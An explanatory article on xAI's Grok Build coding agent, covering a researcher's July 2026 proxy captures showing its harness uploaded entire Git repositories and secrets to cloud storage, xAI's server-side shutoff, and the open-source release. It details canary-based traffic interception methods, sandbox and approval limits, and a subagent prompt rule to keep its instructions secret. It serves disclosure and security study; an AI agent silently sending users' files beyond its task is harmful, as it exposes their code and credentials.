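# xAI's open-source release of Grok Build after the repository uploads of July 2026

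## Background: Grok Build and the discovery that it uploaded whole repositories

Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read and edit files and run commands for programming tasks. It is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and called itself SpaceXAI in its July 2026 statements. xAI published the tool's source code on 15 July 2026, days after a researcher using the name cereblab showed that Grok Build copied users' whole code repositories to the company's cloud storage, including files the agent had never opened.

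The tool was two months old at the time. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported the launch on 14 May. At first only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, which cost $300 a month, could install it, according to Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*. The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026) reported that xAI opened the test version on 25 May to everyone on the cheaper SuperGrok and X Premium Plus plans. Users run it in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, by entering `grok`. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* described a tool for professional engineers that can draft a plan for approval, show each change for review, split large jobs among several agents working in parallel, and run unattended inside scripts.

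Many developers probably first encountered Grok Build in July. xAI released a new model, Grok 4.5, in the week of 8 July (TryAI, *We made Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, and Claude build the same apps*, 2026). Grok Build was the easiest way to use it, according to Gergely in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people run by typing.) By December 2026, SpaceX had also renamed Cursor, a coding tool it had acquired, "Grok Build" (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026). The events of July concern the terminal tool, not Cursor.

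### What a coding agent has to send

SpaceXAI's *grok-build*, the page where xAI published the code, describes the tool as a "coding agent harness". A harness is the software that runs on the user's own machine, while the model runs on the company's servers. When a user types a request, the harness sends it to the model with instructions and some text from the project. The model returns text or a proposed action, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

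The model receives only what the harness sends it. The harness can read anything its user can read, and nothing in this design prevents it from sending files somewhere other than the model.

Grok Build usually works on a repository, which contains a project's files and the history of changes to them, recorded by the version-control program Git. Each time a developer commits, Git stores the state of every file it tracks. Developers can tell Git to ignore certain files, typically build products and files containing passwords. People often forget that if someone commits a password by mistake and deletes it the next day, it disappears from the current files but stays in the history. A Git bundle packs the tracked files and their history into a single file, and anyone who has the bundle can rebuild the repository with one command, `git clone`.

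An agent with a remote model must send some code off the user's machine, because the model cannot fix a function it has not received. The Hacker News, a security news site, made this point in its report on the case, as did cereblab. Gergely says agents usually send the parts of the code they have read. Some tools also index the whole project so that the agent can find things quickly, but this does not require the company to keep a copy. According to Gergely, Cursor computes the index on the user's machine, sends embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of pieces of text) to the server, and stores none of the code there.

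Uploading a whole repository exposes more than an agent's normal reading does, though an agent may read most of a codebase over a long project. The copy includes the repository's history and files the agent didn't need for any task, and it stays in storage after the model has finished with it.

### The captured bundle

The evidence comes from cereblab's *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), an analysis of version 0.2.93 running on a Mac with a normal consumer login. Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so cereblab placed mitmproxy, a free intercepting proxy, between the tool and the internet to decrypt and record each request, then encrypt it again and pass it on. This works only if the computer trusts the proxy's certificate, so cereblab added the certificate to the Mac's trusted list, and Grok Build accepted it. The proxy logged the address, size and server status code of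 every request (200 means the server accepted it) and saved the contents of requests to xAI.

Grok Build sent prompts and the files the agent had read to the model through the endpoint `/v1/responses` (the model channel). It sent other requests to `/v1/storage` (the storage channel), and from there they went to a Google Cloud Storage bucket named `grok-code-session-traces`. The bucket's name appears both in the installed program and in upload records that cereblab copied from the disk.

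To find out which files left the machine, cereblab planted a unique string of characters, or marker, in each test repository so that any match in the traffic could be traced to its source file. The decisive run used a real project of cereblab's own, with a marker in a file called `never_read_canary.txt`. The prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. During that run, Grok Build sent a Git bundle over the storage channel in a 152,102-byte request, which the server accepted. cereblab ran `git clone` on the captured bundle and recovered a history of four commits and 47 files, including the planted file with its marker intact. The same procedure on a second, unrelated repository produced a 31,743-byte bundle, from which cereblab recovered a second marker.

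This is very direct evidence of an upload, because anyone can open the bundle and read the file. It does not show that the model ignored its instructions, although the story was often told that way. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an audit by The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI models, disputes that reading because the capture is not evidence of how the model behaved. In an earlier control run by cereblab with nearly the same prompt, the marker from an unread file appeared nowhere in the captured model traffic, which also counts against that reading. The model most likely did as the prompt asked, and the harness uploaded the repository regardless.

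cereblab did not get there at the first attempt. An early draft concluded that the large uploads failed and that the tool deleted them locally. That conclusion rested on a measurement of network use by a single process, which missed both a separate uploading process and transfers that went straight to Google's addresses. cereblab withdrew it. In a later run on the first project, a usage quota cut the session off before the file contents went out, and cereblab could recover only the list of files staged for upload, the unread one included. The complete bundle came after an upgrade to a paid account.

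### The 12 GB repository

A small bundle could not show whether the tool did the same with large projects, so cereblab ran it on a repository of about 12 GB of random data, which does not compress and which the agent had no reason to read. The model channel carried 196,705 bytes (192 KB) in five requests. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB in 73 chunks of about 75 MB each, plus some small requests, and the server accepted them all. cereblab stopped the capture while the tool was still sending chunks, so the upload was at least 5.10 GiB, but it is not known whether all 12 GB would have been sent.

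The 73 chunks came to 5,476,083,317 bytes. Dividing by the traffic on the model channel gives

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839,

which cereblab rounds to 27,800. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gave the ratio as about 26,000, and the units explain most of the difference. cereblab's 5.10 is in gibibytes, of 1,073,741,824 bytes each, and the 192 is in units of 1,024 bytes. Read as ordinary gigabytes and kilobytes, the rounded figures become 5,100,000,000 ÷ 192,000, or about 26,600, nearly 5 per cent too low. Dropping the hundreds gives the published number.

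Neither figure measures how much more Grok Build took than a typical task needs, although Axios presented the 192 KB as what the coding task required. The repository was filler, and cereblab did not record the prompt. The ratio would have been smaller with a smaller repository and larger with a longer capture. The result matters because 192 KB cannot contain 5 GiB of random data, so the uploaded files cannot have passed through the model first. The upload also did not depend on the model answering. Partway through the session, the server began refusing model requests because the account had used up its quota, and 76 storage requests succeeded at or after the first "too many requests" refusal.

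cereblab also watched smaller repositories go out. One of 64 MB went in a single request. At around 600 MB the tool switched to chunks of about 7.5 MB, and at 3 GB it sent 50 MB parts directly to Google's storage. These observations suggest that the volume followed the size of the repository, but cereblab kept the log only for the 12 GB run. The tool also staged its snapshots on the user's disk before sending them, and cereblab found that under load this queue could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk.

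### The file of secrets

cereblab also put a fake API key and a fake database password in a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and let Grok Build read the file. Both values appeared unaltered in a 48,070-byte request on the model channel.

Any agent that passes a file's contents to a remote model will send the secrets in it too, unless something in the harness filters them out. Grok Build's case differs because it also packed the contents into an archive of the session. cereblab caught that archive in the upload queue and found the same two values inside. The evidence that the storage channel accepted uploads comes from the log of the 12 GB run, so it is an inference, though a modest one, that this particular archive was uploaded. cereblab also cautioned that the fake values did not look like real keys, which tend to have recognisable formats, so a redaction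 filter that catches only those formats would have missed them.

Gergely called the handling of `.env` files reckless and said the tool should at least have encrypted them. The captures show that Grok Build did not remove the secrets before sending the files, but they neither support nor refute the complaint about encryption. The requests travelled over an encrypted connection, and how xAI stored the data afterwards is unknown.

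### Other machines

cereblab's results did not stay on one computer for long. On 13 July a user named wetlink, commenting under cereblab's analysis, reported the same version of the program, byte for byte, on a second Mac. The tool's own log there listed 339 events in which it had queued a repository snapshot for upload. They covered four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents, settings and often login keys.

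The 339 events could have come from far fewer sessions, because Grok Build could take a snapshot before and after each turn of a conversation. An entry in the queue also does not prove that the snapshot arrived. The log is still valuable because it records ordinary use over time rather than a test designed to provoke an upload. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* reports that two more users said their logs also seemed to show uploads of private repositories. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on the most alarming account, from a user who had started the tool in a home directory and described seeing it upload SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), a password manager's database, and personal photos and videos. No published capture backs that account, but it is consistent with the home-directory entry in wetlink's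 log.

### Whether other agents did the same

cereblab compared Grok Build with rival tools, and The Hacker News reported the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it hit a quota before finishing a realistic task, so its July result is incomplete.

In October The Stochastic Parrot repeated the exercise with newer versions of all three tools, running each three times. It found neither a planted marker nor the signature of a Git bundle in any request. The one large transfer outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, which contained no file contents. The site acknowledges that it tested only one prompt on one machine with default settings. The October tests also cannot show what the July versions did, and the site lists as its judge Claude Opus 5, a model from the company that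 makes Claude Code.

Together, the two comparisons make it likely that Grok Build was the only one of the big four to upload whole repositories. They are not enough to support Gergely's broader statement that the major competitors have never violated users' trust in this way. They also cover only what the tools send, and a company can also keep data it receives through the model channel. Axios noted that Anthropic had begun to keep user data for two of its models for 30 days, even though several business customers had agreements that it would keep none.

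### What the captures leave open

cereblab's analysis includes a list of things it did not prove, and training comes first. The captures show that code left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted it for storage. Whether anyone then used it to train a model is not something a proxy on the user's side can reveal. The same goes for whether xAI's staff looked at it.

The evidence on ignored files is less clear. The Hacker News wrote that a file Git ignored and nobody had ever committed stayed out of the bundle, as one would expect, since a bundle packs only committed material. But cereblab did not test this, and the program also contained references to snapshots in an ordinary archive format, which can hold any file. Few people keep their home directory under Git, so if the home-directory reports are right, the tool may sometimes have gathered more than tracked files. Nobody has published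 a capture that settles the question.

The large upload succeeded on a free account, and the bundle uploads succeeded on a paid account with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. cereblab did not try every combination of account and settings, and both detailed reports came from Macs running a single version. Axios said the remaining unknowns included how many users and which versions were affected, and how long the data was stored.

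### The date of the discovery

Reports disagree about when cereblab first published. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, gives Friday 10 July. The Stack gives Saturday 11 July. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* gives 12 July, as does a passage from the technology site The Register quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. AInauten's *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* also cites The Register, but for Monday 13 July.

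The finding most likely became public on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, which is also how Axios dated it, but the sources do not show on which day. Only the vendor's post supports 10 July. Monday the 13th is too late, because wetlink had already repeated the finding and published countermeasures by then, and xAI later dated its first change in response to users' complaints to 12 July. By Monday the uploads had stopped on cereblab's machine, although the installed program was still version 0.2.93, because xAI had switched them off from its servers.

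## The release of 15 July: how it came about and what was published

The setting that stopped the uploads was in the configuration that Grok Build fetches from xAI's servers. On Monday 13 July cereblab found the line `disable_codebase_upload: true` in the servers' reply. The Verge reported that cereblab's tests that day showed that the upload "no longer fires". The installed program still contained the code for uploading repositories.

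Such a setting, which engineers call a server-side flag, lets a company turn a feature on or off for all users at once, without waiting for them to install an update. Axios inferred from the absence of an update that xAI had made the change on its own servers. Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business who was tracking the uploads separately, also saw them stop and traced the change to a flag, according to Gergely. A flag is easy to reverse, and CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reported researchers' warnings that xAI could turn the uploads back on at any time.

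xAI published no security advisory. An advisory normally lists the affected versions, describes what leaked and tells users what to do about it, which here would have meant replacing any passwords or keys in an uploaded repository. Even after the code came out, CyberInsider noted, xAI had not said what it had collected, from how many users, or how long it had stored the data, and it had not said whether it would notify the people affected. Anyone who missed the news that week had no new version to install, and so no release notes to read.

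xAI gives an earlier date, 12 July, for a related change. In a statement that Slashdot reproduced from The Register, the company said that from that day it no longer retained Grok Build users' data by default. Retaining data is a separate matter from receiving it, so this change alone would not have kept repositories on people's machines. The hour at which xAI set the upload flag is not public. cereblab's observation on the 13th shows only that it was in place by then.

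### xAI's first answers

The company first replied on X on the Monday. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, gives the text in translation. xAI said it stored no code or session traces from teams with zero data retention, an arrangement mainly for business customers, or from anyone who used Grok Build with an API key. An API key is an access code for paying per request instead of by subscription. xAI said everyone else could type `/privacy` in the tool to turn retention off, which would also delete data already sent. Two members of the technical staff, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, repeated these assurances to angry users.

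The reply did not explain why the tool had been copying whole repositories. Two days later, Willison (2026) wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that he had still seen no official explanation.

Musk went further than his staff and promised, in a reply to Milich, that the company would delete all the data users had uploaded so far. In another post he asked users to let the company keep "some amount of data" because it helps with debugging. Eklund, who introduced himself as a huge fan of Musk's work, answered that xAI seemed to have collected entire repositories containing sensitive information, much more than debugging traces.

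The order of events on Monday is a little uncertain. CBINEWS reported that cereblab confirmed the flag some hours after xAI's statement, but xAI may have set the flag well before that confirmation. Axios also quoted the Monday statement, so CyberInsider was wrong to write that xAI did not address the controversy publicly until it released the code.

### The promise to open the code

A competitor may have prompted xAI to publish the code. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the uploads "concerning", a word Musk often uses about things he dislikes. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, has a public harness, so anyone could find any hidden upload function by reading the code. One commenter in skp1995's *Grok Build is open source*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, said Codex had been open from the start. A few hours after Altman's post, Musk committed to publishing Grok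 Build's code.

Gergely, who reported this exchange, concluded that Altman's comment had influenced Musk. The timing fits, but Musk was already under heavy criticism from users and had just promised to delete their data, so he may well have released the code without Altman's comment. Musk's stated reason was that open code would make people trust the product more.

Reports also differ on when Musk made his promises. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese technology report, dates both the promise to delete the data and the promise to open the code to 14 July. Axios dates the deletion promise to Monday 13 July. Time zones could explain the difference, since Monday afternoon in the United States is already Tuesday in Beijing. Musk probably did promise to open the code on Tuesday the 14th, because Gergely places the release one day after that promise, and Axios's report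 of the 14th covers the deletion but mentions no plan to publish anything.

Musk said the code would be released after an audit for security vulnerabilities, according to a passage from The Register quoted by Slashdot. If he said this on the 14th, the release came about a day later. Reading the codebase's some 845,000 lines in 24 hours would mean covering about 35,000 lines an hour. Automated tools can do that, and xAI may have begun before Musk spoke. The company has published no audit report, and none of the coverage describes what an audit examined or found. With the release, xAI invited outside researchers to look for security problems through its bug bounty programme, which pays $100 to $20,000 per report, depending on severity.

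On 15 July Musk also wrote that the entire codebase of X, the social network, would become open source once the company had finished reviewing it for vulnerabilities. He added that outside reviewers would be able to check that the published code was the code actually running, but this offer did not cover Grok Build.

### What xAI said on the day

xAI published the code on Wednesday 15 July and announced it in a blog post and a series of posts on X. Only the posts on X deal with privacy.

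The blog post, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), called publication "the most direct way to build toward a robust and reliable harness" but did not explain how publication would lead to one. The usual argument is that outsiders who can read a program will find faults its makers missed, and xAI did point out that readers can now follow the harness from assembling context to carrying out the model's requests.

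xAI also said that open code makes the tool easier to extend. People who write additions for a coding agent often have to guess from the documentation how the agent will load and call them, and the source settles such questions.

The remaining reason was local use. A developer can compile Grok Build, connect it to a model running on their own hardware, and control everything from a configuration file, `config.toml`. xAI called this "local-first". The prompts and the files the agent reads then go to the developer's own machine instead of to xAI, an obvious attraction after the events of the previous days. The blog post presents this as just another feature and does not mention the uploads, the deletion of data or the change to retention.

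On X, xAI wrote that it was responding to "user questions about privacy". It acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default from users without zero data retention, and said it had changed this after their feedback. It then listed the open-source harness, the deletion and the new default as together giving users "complete user privacy". xAI therefore presented the release as part of its answer to the complaints, but only on X. It referred there to "data upload" and "data retention" in general terms and did not say that the tool had packed up and sent whole repositories.

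### The reset of usage limits

xAI also reset the usage limits of all users that day, as 东方财富网's *马斯克旗下SpaceXAI宣布开源Grok Build* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, recorded. A Grok subscription comes with a certain allowance of model use per period. When subscribers have used it up, the service refuses further requests until the next period begins. A reset puts the count back to zero. Someone who had run out on 14 July could start work again on the 15th, but the allowance was no bigger than before, and the next request began to use it up again.

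Some outlets reported instead that xAI had abolished the limits. Gagadget wrote in the Ukrainian headline of *Grok Build стає відкритим* (2026) that Musk "removes limits", and made the same claim in its English, German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian editions. The Russian site iXBT.com correctly wrote "limits reset" in the headline of *Исходный код Grok Build Илона Маска открыли для всех* (2026).

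Users' remarks confirm that the limits stayed in place. Less than a day after the release, a SuperGrok subscriber wrote in the Hacker News thread that they were about to hit their weekly limit and were thinking of paying for the more expensive plan. In November, TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* reported complaints about cuts to usage. One user had run out of usage four days early and asked Musk for a reset.

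The value of the July reset is hard to estimate because, according to Amplifying's profile of Grok Build, xAI published no usage quotas for the tool on any subscription during the beta. Users also gained more from the reset if they had already used most of their weekly allowance. The limits apply to xAI's servers, so they do not affect anyone who connects the self-compiled program to their own model.

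### What the repository contains

xAI published the source code of the harness, which is written in Rust, a programming language, and divided into packages that Rust programmers call crates. In its announcement SpaceXAI listed four main parts: the agent loop, the tools, the terminal interface and the extension system.

The agent loop runs the exchange between the harness and the model, so its code shows what the model receives. Most of the loop is in a crate called `xai-grok-shell`, where Willison also found leftover code for uploading to Google Cloud.

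The tools carry out the actions that the model proposes, such as editing a file or running a command. xAI adapted some of them from other projects. Willison found versions of four tools from Codex, including `apply_patch`, which edits files, and `grep_files`, which searches them. Another eight came from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, including its tools for running shell commands and keeping a to-do list. A notices file in the repository lists them as "ported from" those projects. Both projects allow copying as long as the licence and credits are kept, and in Willison's view xAI appears to have met those conditions.

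It is less clear why one agent needs several tools for the same job. Willison guessed that Grok Build switches between the sets, perhaps when it detects settings left by Codex, Claude or Cursor, but he was not confident.

The terminal interface draws the screen, handles the keyboard and mouse, and includes the views in which users approve a plan or inspect changes to a file. It also has a component, singled out by Willison, that turns diagrams written in Mermaid, a text notation for charts, into pictures made of text characters. He had an AI model convert that component to run in a web browser, and another programmer soon had it translated into the language Go.

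The extension system lets users add to the agent's abilities. Skills are written instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of work, and plugins are packages of additions. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after an edit. MCP servers are separate programs that give the agent more tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Subagents are extra copies of the agent that handle part of a job for the main one.

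The repository also contains the system prompts, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model along with the user's request. There is one for the main agent and another for the subagents. Willison noticed that the subagents' prompt tells them not to reveal its contents to the user, while the main prompt has no such rule. The rule no longer keeps the prompt secret, since both files are public, and it may be left over from before anyone planned a release.

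### How large it is

Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust in Grok Build, about 11 per cent fewer than the 950,933 lines he gave for Codex. He wrote that terminal coding agents were much more complex than he had realised.

Some reports put the code at more than a million lines. This may be consistent with Willison's figure, because his counting tool leaves out blank lines and comments (programmers' notes that the computer ignores). If these make up just 16 per cent of all lines, the full count is more than a million. Chinese reports, such as the one from 虎嗅网, often give 840,000, which is Willison's number rounded down.

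The total also depends on whose code one counts. About 3 per cent of the lines, or some 25,000, are vendored, meaning that xAI copied another project's source into its own repository. A line count also does not separate out the tools that xAI adapted from Codex and OpenCode. The more than 24,000 tests make up another large part of the total. Because xAI replaces the code from time to time with a newer copy, counts made in different months will differ even if the method is the same.

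A line count measures how much code there is to read, which matters for a release meant to let people check the program. It is a poor guide to the code's quality or to how much the tool can do.

### The licence and the rules for outsiders

xAI released its own code under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that companies use widely. Anyone may run the code, change it, pass it on or build it into a product they sell. In return they must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also grants the use of any patents that contributors hold on the code, but it gives no right to the Grok name. Code that came from other projects keeps its original licence.

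People began using these rights at once, and within a day a commenter in the Hacker News thread had listed eight forks, or independently modified copies. One, "gork-build", stopped sending usage data to xAI and blocked automatic updates from the company's site. Another let users choose among models from several providers. A sceptic in the thread predicted that all of them would be abandoned within a year.

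General interest was high too. 虎嗅网 reported that the project received 12,100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project or show approval, in under 20 hours. In August SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed 26,700 stars and 5,000 forks. Neither number is a good measure of how many people examined the code, since starring takes one click and many forks are never changed.

The licence does not give outsiders any say in xAI's own version. SpaceXAI wrote in the README, the repository's introductory page, that it does not accept external contributions. Outsiders who find a bug can fix it only in their own copy, or report it if it concerns security, whereas many open-source projects let them submit a fix for the maintainers to consider. CyberInsider was therefore wrong to tell readers that they could contribute improvements. xAI's wording encouraged the mistake, because the company wrote on X that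 open-sourcing "allows anyone to support making a reliable and robust harness".

xAI develops Grok Build in a private monorepo, a single repository that holds many of a company's projects, and periodically copies Grok Build's code to GitHub. A file named `SOURCE_REV` identifies the version of the monorepo each copy came from, so xAI's engineers can find the exact original. Outsiders can see that the identifier has changed between two copies, but they cannot access the monorepo.

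On 15 July the public commit history consisted of one commit containing all the code, which Amplifying describes as a bulk commit by an automated account. Willison regretted that it gave no insight into how the codebase had developed. A normal history would show when a programmer added the upload feature, how they described it, and how it changed before July, but none of that can be recovered from the published files. Companies often start a public repository this way because old commits can contain passwords, employees' names and unrelated business, and cleaning them takes time.

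### What stayed closed

The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reported that xAI had published the "full source code". That is a fair description of the harness, which is only one part of the service subscribers use.

The release did not include the weights (learned parameters) of Grok 4.5, the model most people used with Grok Build. A developer who wants to run everything locally therefore has to supply a different model, and the results may be better or worse than those xAI's subscribers get. xAI has released a model before. Grok-1, an early model, is the most popular item on the company's GitHub page.

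xAI also kept the code of its servers. They receive the prompts and, until July, accepted the repository snapshots. They hold whatever the company retains, and they send out the settings that switched the uploads off. The published code can show what the harness is able to send and under which conditions. What happens to the data after it arrives depends on software and company practice that remain private.

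The process that produces the official program is private as well. The README gives separate commands for installing xAI's ready-made program and for compiling the published source. The compiled program is named `xai-grok-pager`, which the official installer changes to `grok`. xAI offers ready-made programs for macOS, Linux and Windows, but it supports compiling only on the first two and does not test it on Windows. The README also warns readers not to edit the project's main configuration file by hand, because a program generates it. These are signs that xAI builds its own version differently, and the first outsider to run the tests soon found traces of that separate process.

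### The tests that would not compile

Elliot Arledge, a kernel engineer, downloaded the repository and tried to run its automated tests, which check whether each part of the code behaves as it should. They did not compile and produced more than 190 errors, which Gergely quoted together with the explanation.

All of the errors had the same cause. Rust programmers can mark code as test-only, and the compiler then skips it in normal builds. Suppose crate A's tests call a test-only function in crate B. Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, compiles A in test mode but B in normal mode, so the function is missing and A's tests fail to compile. The same tests compile under Bazel, a build tool that large companies often use for monorepos, because it sets up test builds differently. Arledge also found a setting called `default-bazel` in about 20 of the configuration files, where it had no effect. The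 code had evidently been developed with Bazel, and xAI had published it for use with Cargo without running the full set of tests under Cargo.

Arledge then fixed the problem. Most of the helpers were harmless and could be made available, but one involved a signing key, so Arledge made it accessible only to tests. When the tests ran, 24,663 passed and 28 failed. Arledge attributed all 28 failures to existing bugs that the compile errors had hidden. Some tests read the user's real Claude Code settings instead of a prepared sample, others failed because of how macOS arranges its folders, and one tool was missing from the list the program uses to find its tools.

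Arledge asked whether anyone at xAI had tried downloading and running the repository before publishing it. Almost certainly nobody there had run the complete set of tests, because a single attempt would have revealed the errors. In the README, xAI recommends testing one crate at a time because building everything is slow, so its engineers may have checked only a few. Gergely thought that the team had orders to publish as soon as possible and did so.

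The failure Arledge reported affected only the tests, which are built separately from the program. Gergely wrote of improvements that would later let developers "compile the repo and run tests", which implied that the program could not yet be built, but one of the forks that appeared within a day already compiled it from source. The pass rate after the repair also suggests that xAI had tested the code thoroughly in its own environment. The packaging was rushed, as one would expect when a company has about a day to turn part of a private monorepo into a public project.

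## What the published code shows about the handling of users' data

The list of components in SpaceXAI's announcement left out two parts of the repository that matter for users' data: the telemetry code, which reports on how people use the tool, and what remained of the code for uploading to Google Cloud.

Few people have published analyses of these parts of the code. The most specific is still Willison's, which he wrote within hours of the release, using Claude Code to help search the files.

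### How a file reaches the model

According to the repository's README, xAI's *Grok Build (grok)*, the `xai-grok-workspace` package works with the user's file system and Git, `xai-grok-tools` holds the tools the model can request, and `xai-grok-shell` runs the agent. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source — What Exactly Was Opened?* (2026), an analysis on the site yage.ai, describes how the client scans the project for relevant files and assembles context for the model, which then proposes a step for the client to carry out.

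Files can therefore enter a request either because the client selects them or because the model calls a tool to retrieve them. Willison's list of tools includes `list_dir` and `glob`, which find files by folder or by name, `grep`, which searches inside them, and `read`, which returns a file's text. That text goes to the model with the next request.

The code shows which files the client adds by itself, but not which ones the model will request, because that depends on the task. cereblab found that Grok Build would open any file relevant to the task, including `.env`. In the test with fake secrets, the requests to the model contained all six planted markers, which came from ordinary source files and the README as well as the two secrets.

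According to *Grok Build is now open source* (2026), a post on the software company Appwrite's blog, the client can communicate with the model in three formats, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It can therefore use a model on the user's own computer, but Appwrite warns that a shell command, a plugin or an MCP server can still send data elsewhere.

The request may also carry more than the prompt and the files. In *Medley*, a fork of Grok Build that works with several model providers, ImL1s warns that a local model server can receive the user's xAI access token unless the user chooses a setting for models that need no key. Anyone who holds the token can act as the user towards xAI, so this matters mainly if somebody else runs the server. Medley also leaves out two headers, containing a user ID and a deployment ID, when it contacts other companies' servers, which implies that xAI's version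 sends them. This evidence comes from a fork developer's account of what the fork changed, and a captured request would be stronger evidence.

### Approvals and the sandbox

The client determines which of the model's proposed commands can run immediately and which need the user's approval. In plan mode, it blocks the editing tools, according to Brethof AI's *Grok Build review*. Users can also write hooks that block an action and return a reason.

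The tool also has sandbox profiles, which restrict which files the agent can access and what it can reach over the network. The software vendor Verdent points out that they are off by default, so they protect only users who turn them on.

Approvals could not have prevented the repository uploads, because they apply to actions the model proposes, and in July the harness uploaded the repositories on its own. In cereblab's main test, the model only had to answer "OK", so the user had no command to approve or refuse.

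Blocking a network address would not have helped much either. cereblab recorded the prompts and the Git bundle going to different endpoints on the same xAI server, so a firewall rule against that server would have stopped the agent from working at all. With a repository of about 3 GB, much larger than most people's, cereblab saw the client send parts straight to Google's storage service. A firewall rule could have blocked that upload without blocking the model requests.

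### Secrets

cereblab's fake key and password went out unaltered in July. A client could search each request for likely secrets and replace them with a placeholder before sending it. Willison, yage.ai and Appwrite describe many parts of the published client, and none of them describes a filter of this kind. That is weak evidence in a codebase of more than 800,000 lines.

The published code makes it easier to test whether the client sends keys from the files it reads. A developer can compile the client, connect it to a model server on the same computer, let the agent read a file containing a fake key, and inspect the request that arrives. cereblab needed an intercepting proxy and a trusted certificate to see such a request. The fake key should have a realistic format, which cereblab's did not. If the key did not appear in the request, some doubt would remain, because the client might treat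 xAI's own servers differently.

### Usage data and session traces

According to cereblab, version 0.2.93 sent usage events to Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use software, and to an event collector on xAI's site. These requests were separate from the model and storage channels.

Appwrite describes three kinds of reporting in the published client:

- Anonymous telemetry covers use of the tool.
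- Trace upload has a setting of its own, `trace_upload`.
- An external stream lets an organisation send usage figures to its own collector through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such reports. It is off by default, and even when someone switches it on it leaves out the content of prompts and tool calls unless they enable those separately.

The gork-build fork removes usage reporting, so the code xAI published in July could evidently still send usage data. In October, Brethof AI tested version 1.0.52 on Linux and found telemetry turned off. xAI may have changed the default by then, or the reviewers' setup may have differed from an ordinary login.

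Session traces reveal far more than usage figures. Traces, a service for sharing records of agent sessions, reads Grok Build's session traces, which include the agent's plans, the result of each tool call, retries, and "doom loop" detections. These detections presumably mark where the agent got stuck repeating itself. All of this would help an engineer find out why a session went wrong. The archive that cereblab found in the upload queue also contained the text of files the agent had read, so a trace can hold a good deal of a company's code even if the client never bundles the repository.

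xAI switched off both kinds of upload in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the servers' reply on 13 July contained `trace_upload_enabled: false` as well as the setting that stopped repository uploads. cereblab repeated the test six times with the old program and saw no storage requests. Another developer, Peter Dedene, received the same repository setting on his account, so xAI had not changed it for cereblab alone.

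### The upload code that remained

Willison found remnants of the upload code in a folder of the agent package, `xai-grok-shell/src/upload/`. The file `gcs.rs` can write data to a Google Cloud Storage bucket. The function `upload_session_state()` in `trace.rs` now only returns the error `session_state_upload_unavailable`. He concluded that the uploads "seem to have been disabled now".

The error in `upload_session_state()` is hard-coded, meaning it is written into the function itself. A working version would presumably take the record of a session and pass it on for storage. The published version always returns an error, whatever the user has chosen and however xAI's servers respond. To make it work again, xAI would have to rewrite the function, recompile the program and get the new version onto users' machines.

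A server-side flag stopped the repository uploads. A program with such a flag contains code for both uploading and not uploading, and the server's reply determines which runs. xAI also controlled other details remotely. When cereblab tested the program with "Improve the model" turned off, the servers' reply still enabled trace uploads and limited each file to 1 GiB.

The hard-coded error blocks only the upload of session records through that function. Repository uploads were a separate operation. Willison did not say whether any other part of the program still calls `gcs.rs`. If one does, the client may still be able to send data to Google Cloud. Otherwise, the file never runs. A programmer could check by searching the repository for its callers.

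The wording of the error also fits two explanations, and the published files can't show which is right. xAI may have disabled the function everywhere after the complaints. Or it may have replaced the function only in the published code with a stub, an empty substitute that lets the rest compile, as companies often do when they publish part of a private codebase. "Unavailable" would be a natural message for a stub to return, and the private version could still contain the working function.

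### Comparison with version 0.2.93

cereblab found the names of the old upload components by running `strings`, a standard command that lists the readable text inside a program. Compiled Rust programs often contain the paths of their source files, because error messages refer to them. A path is good evidence that a file went into the program. It tells a reader little about what the code in the file did, or whether it ever ran.

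The names and the captured requests together show fairly clearly how 0.2.93 prepared an upload. The client collected the files in the workspace and listed them in a manifest. In one manifest cereblab recovered, each file had a destination in the storage bucket based on its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the server needs to store only one copy. The log of the 12 GB run includes a request to an address called `batch_exists`, which the client apparently used to check what the server already had. The client queued the data on disk, and a separate background process sent it.

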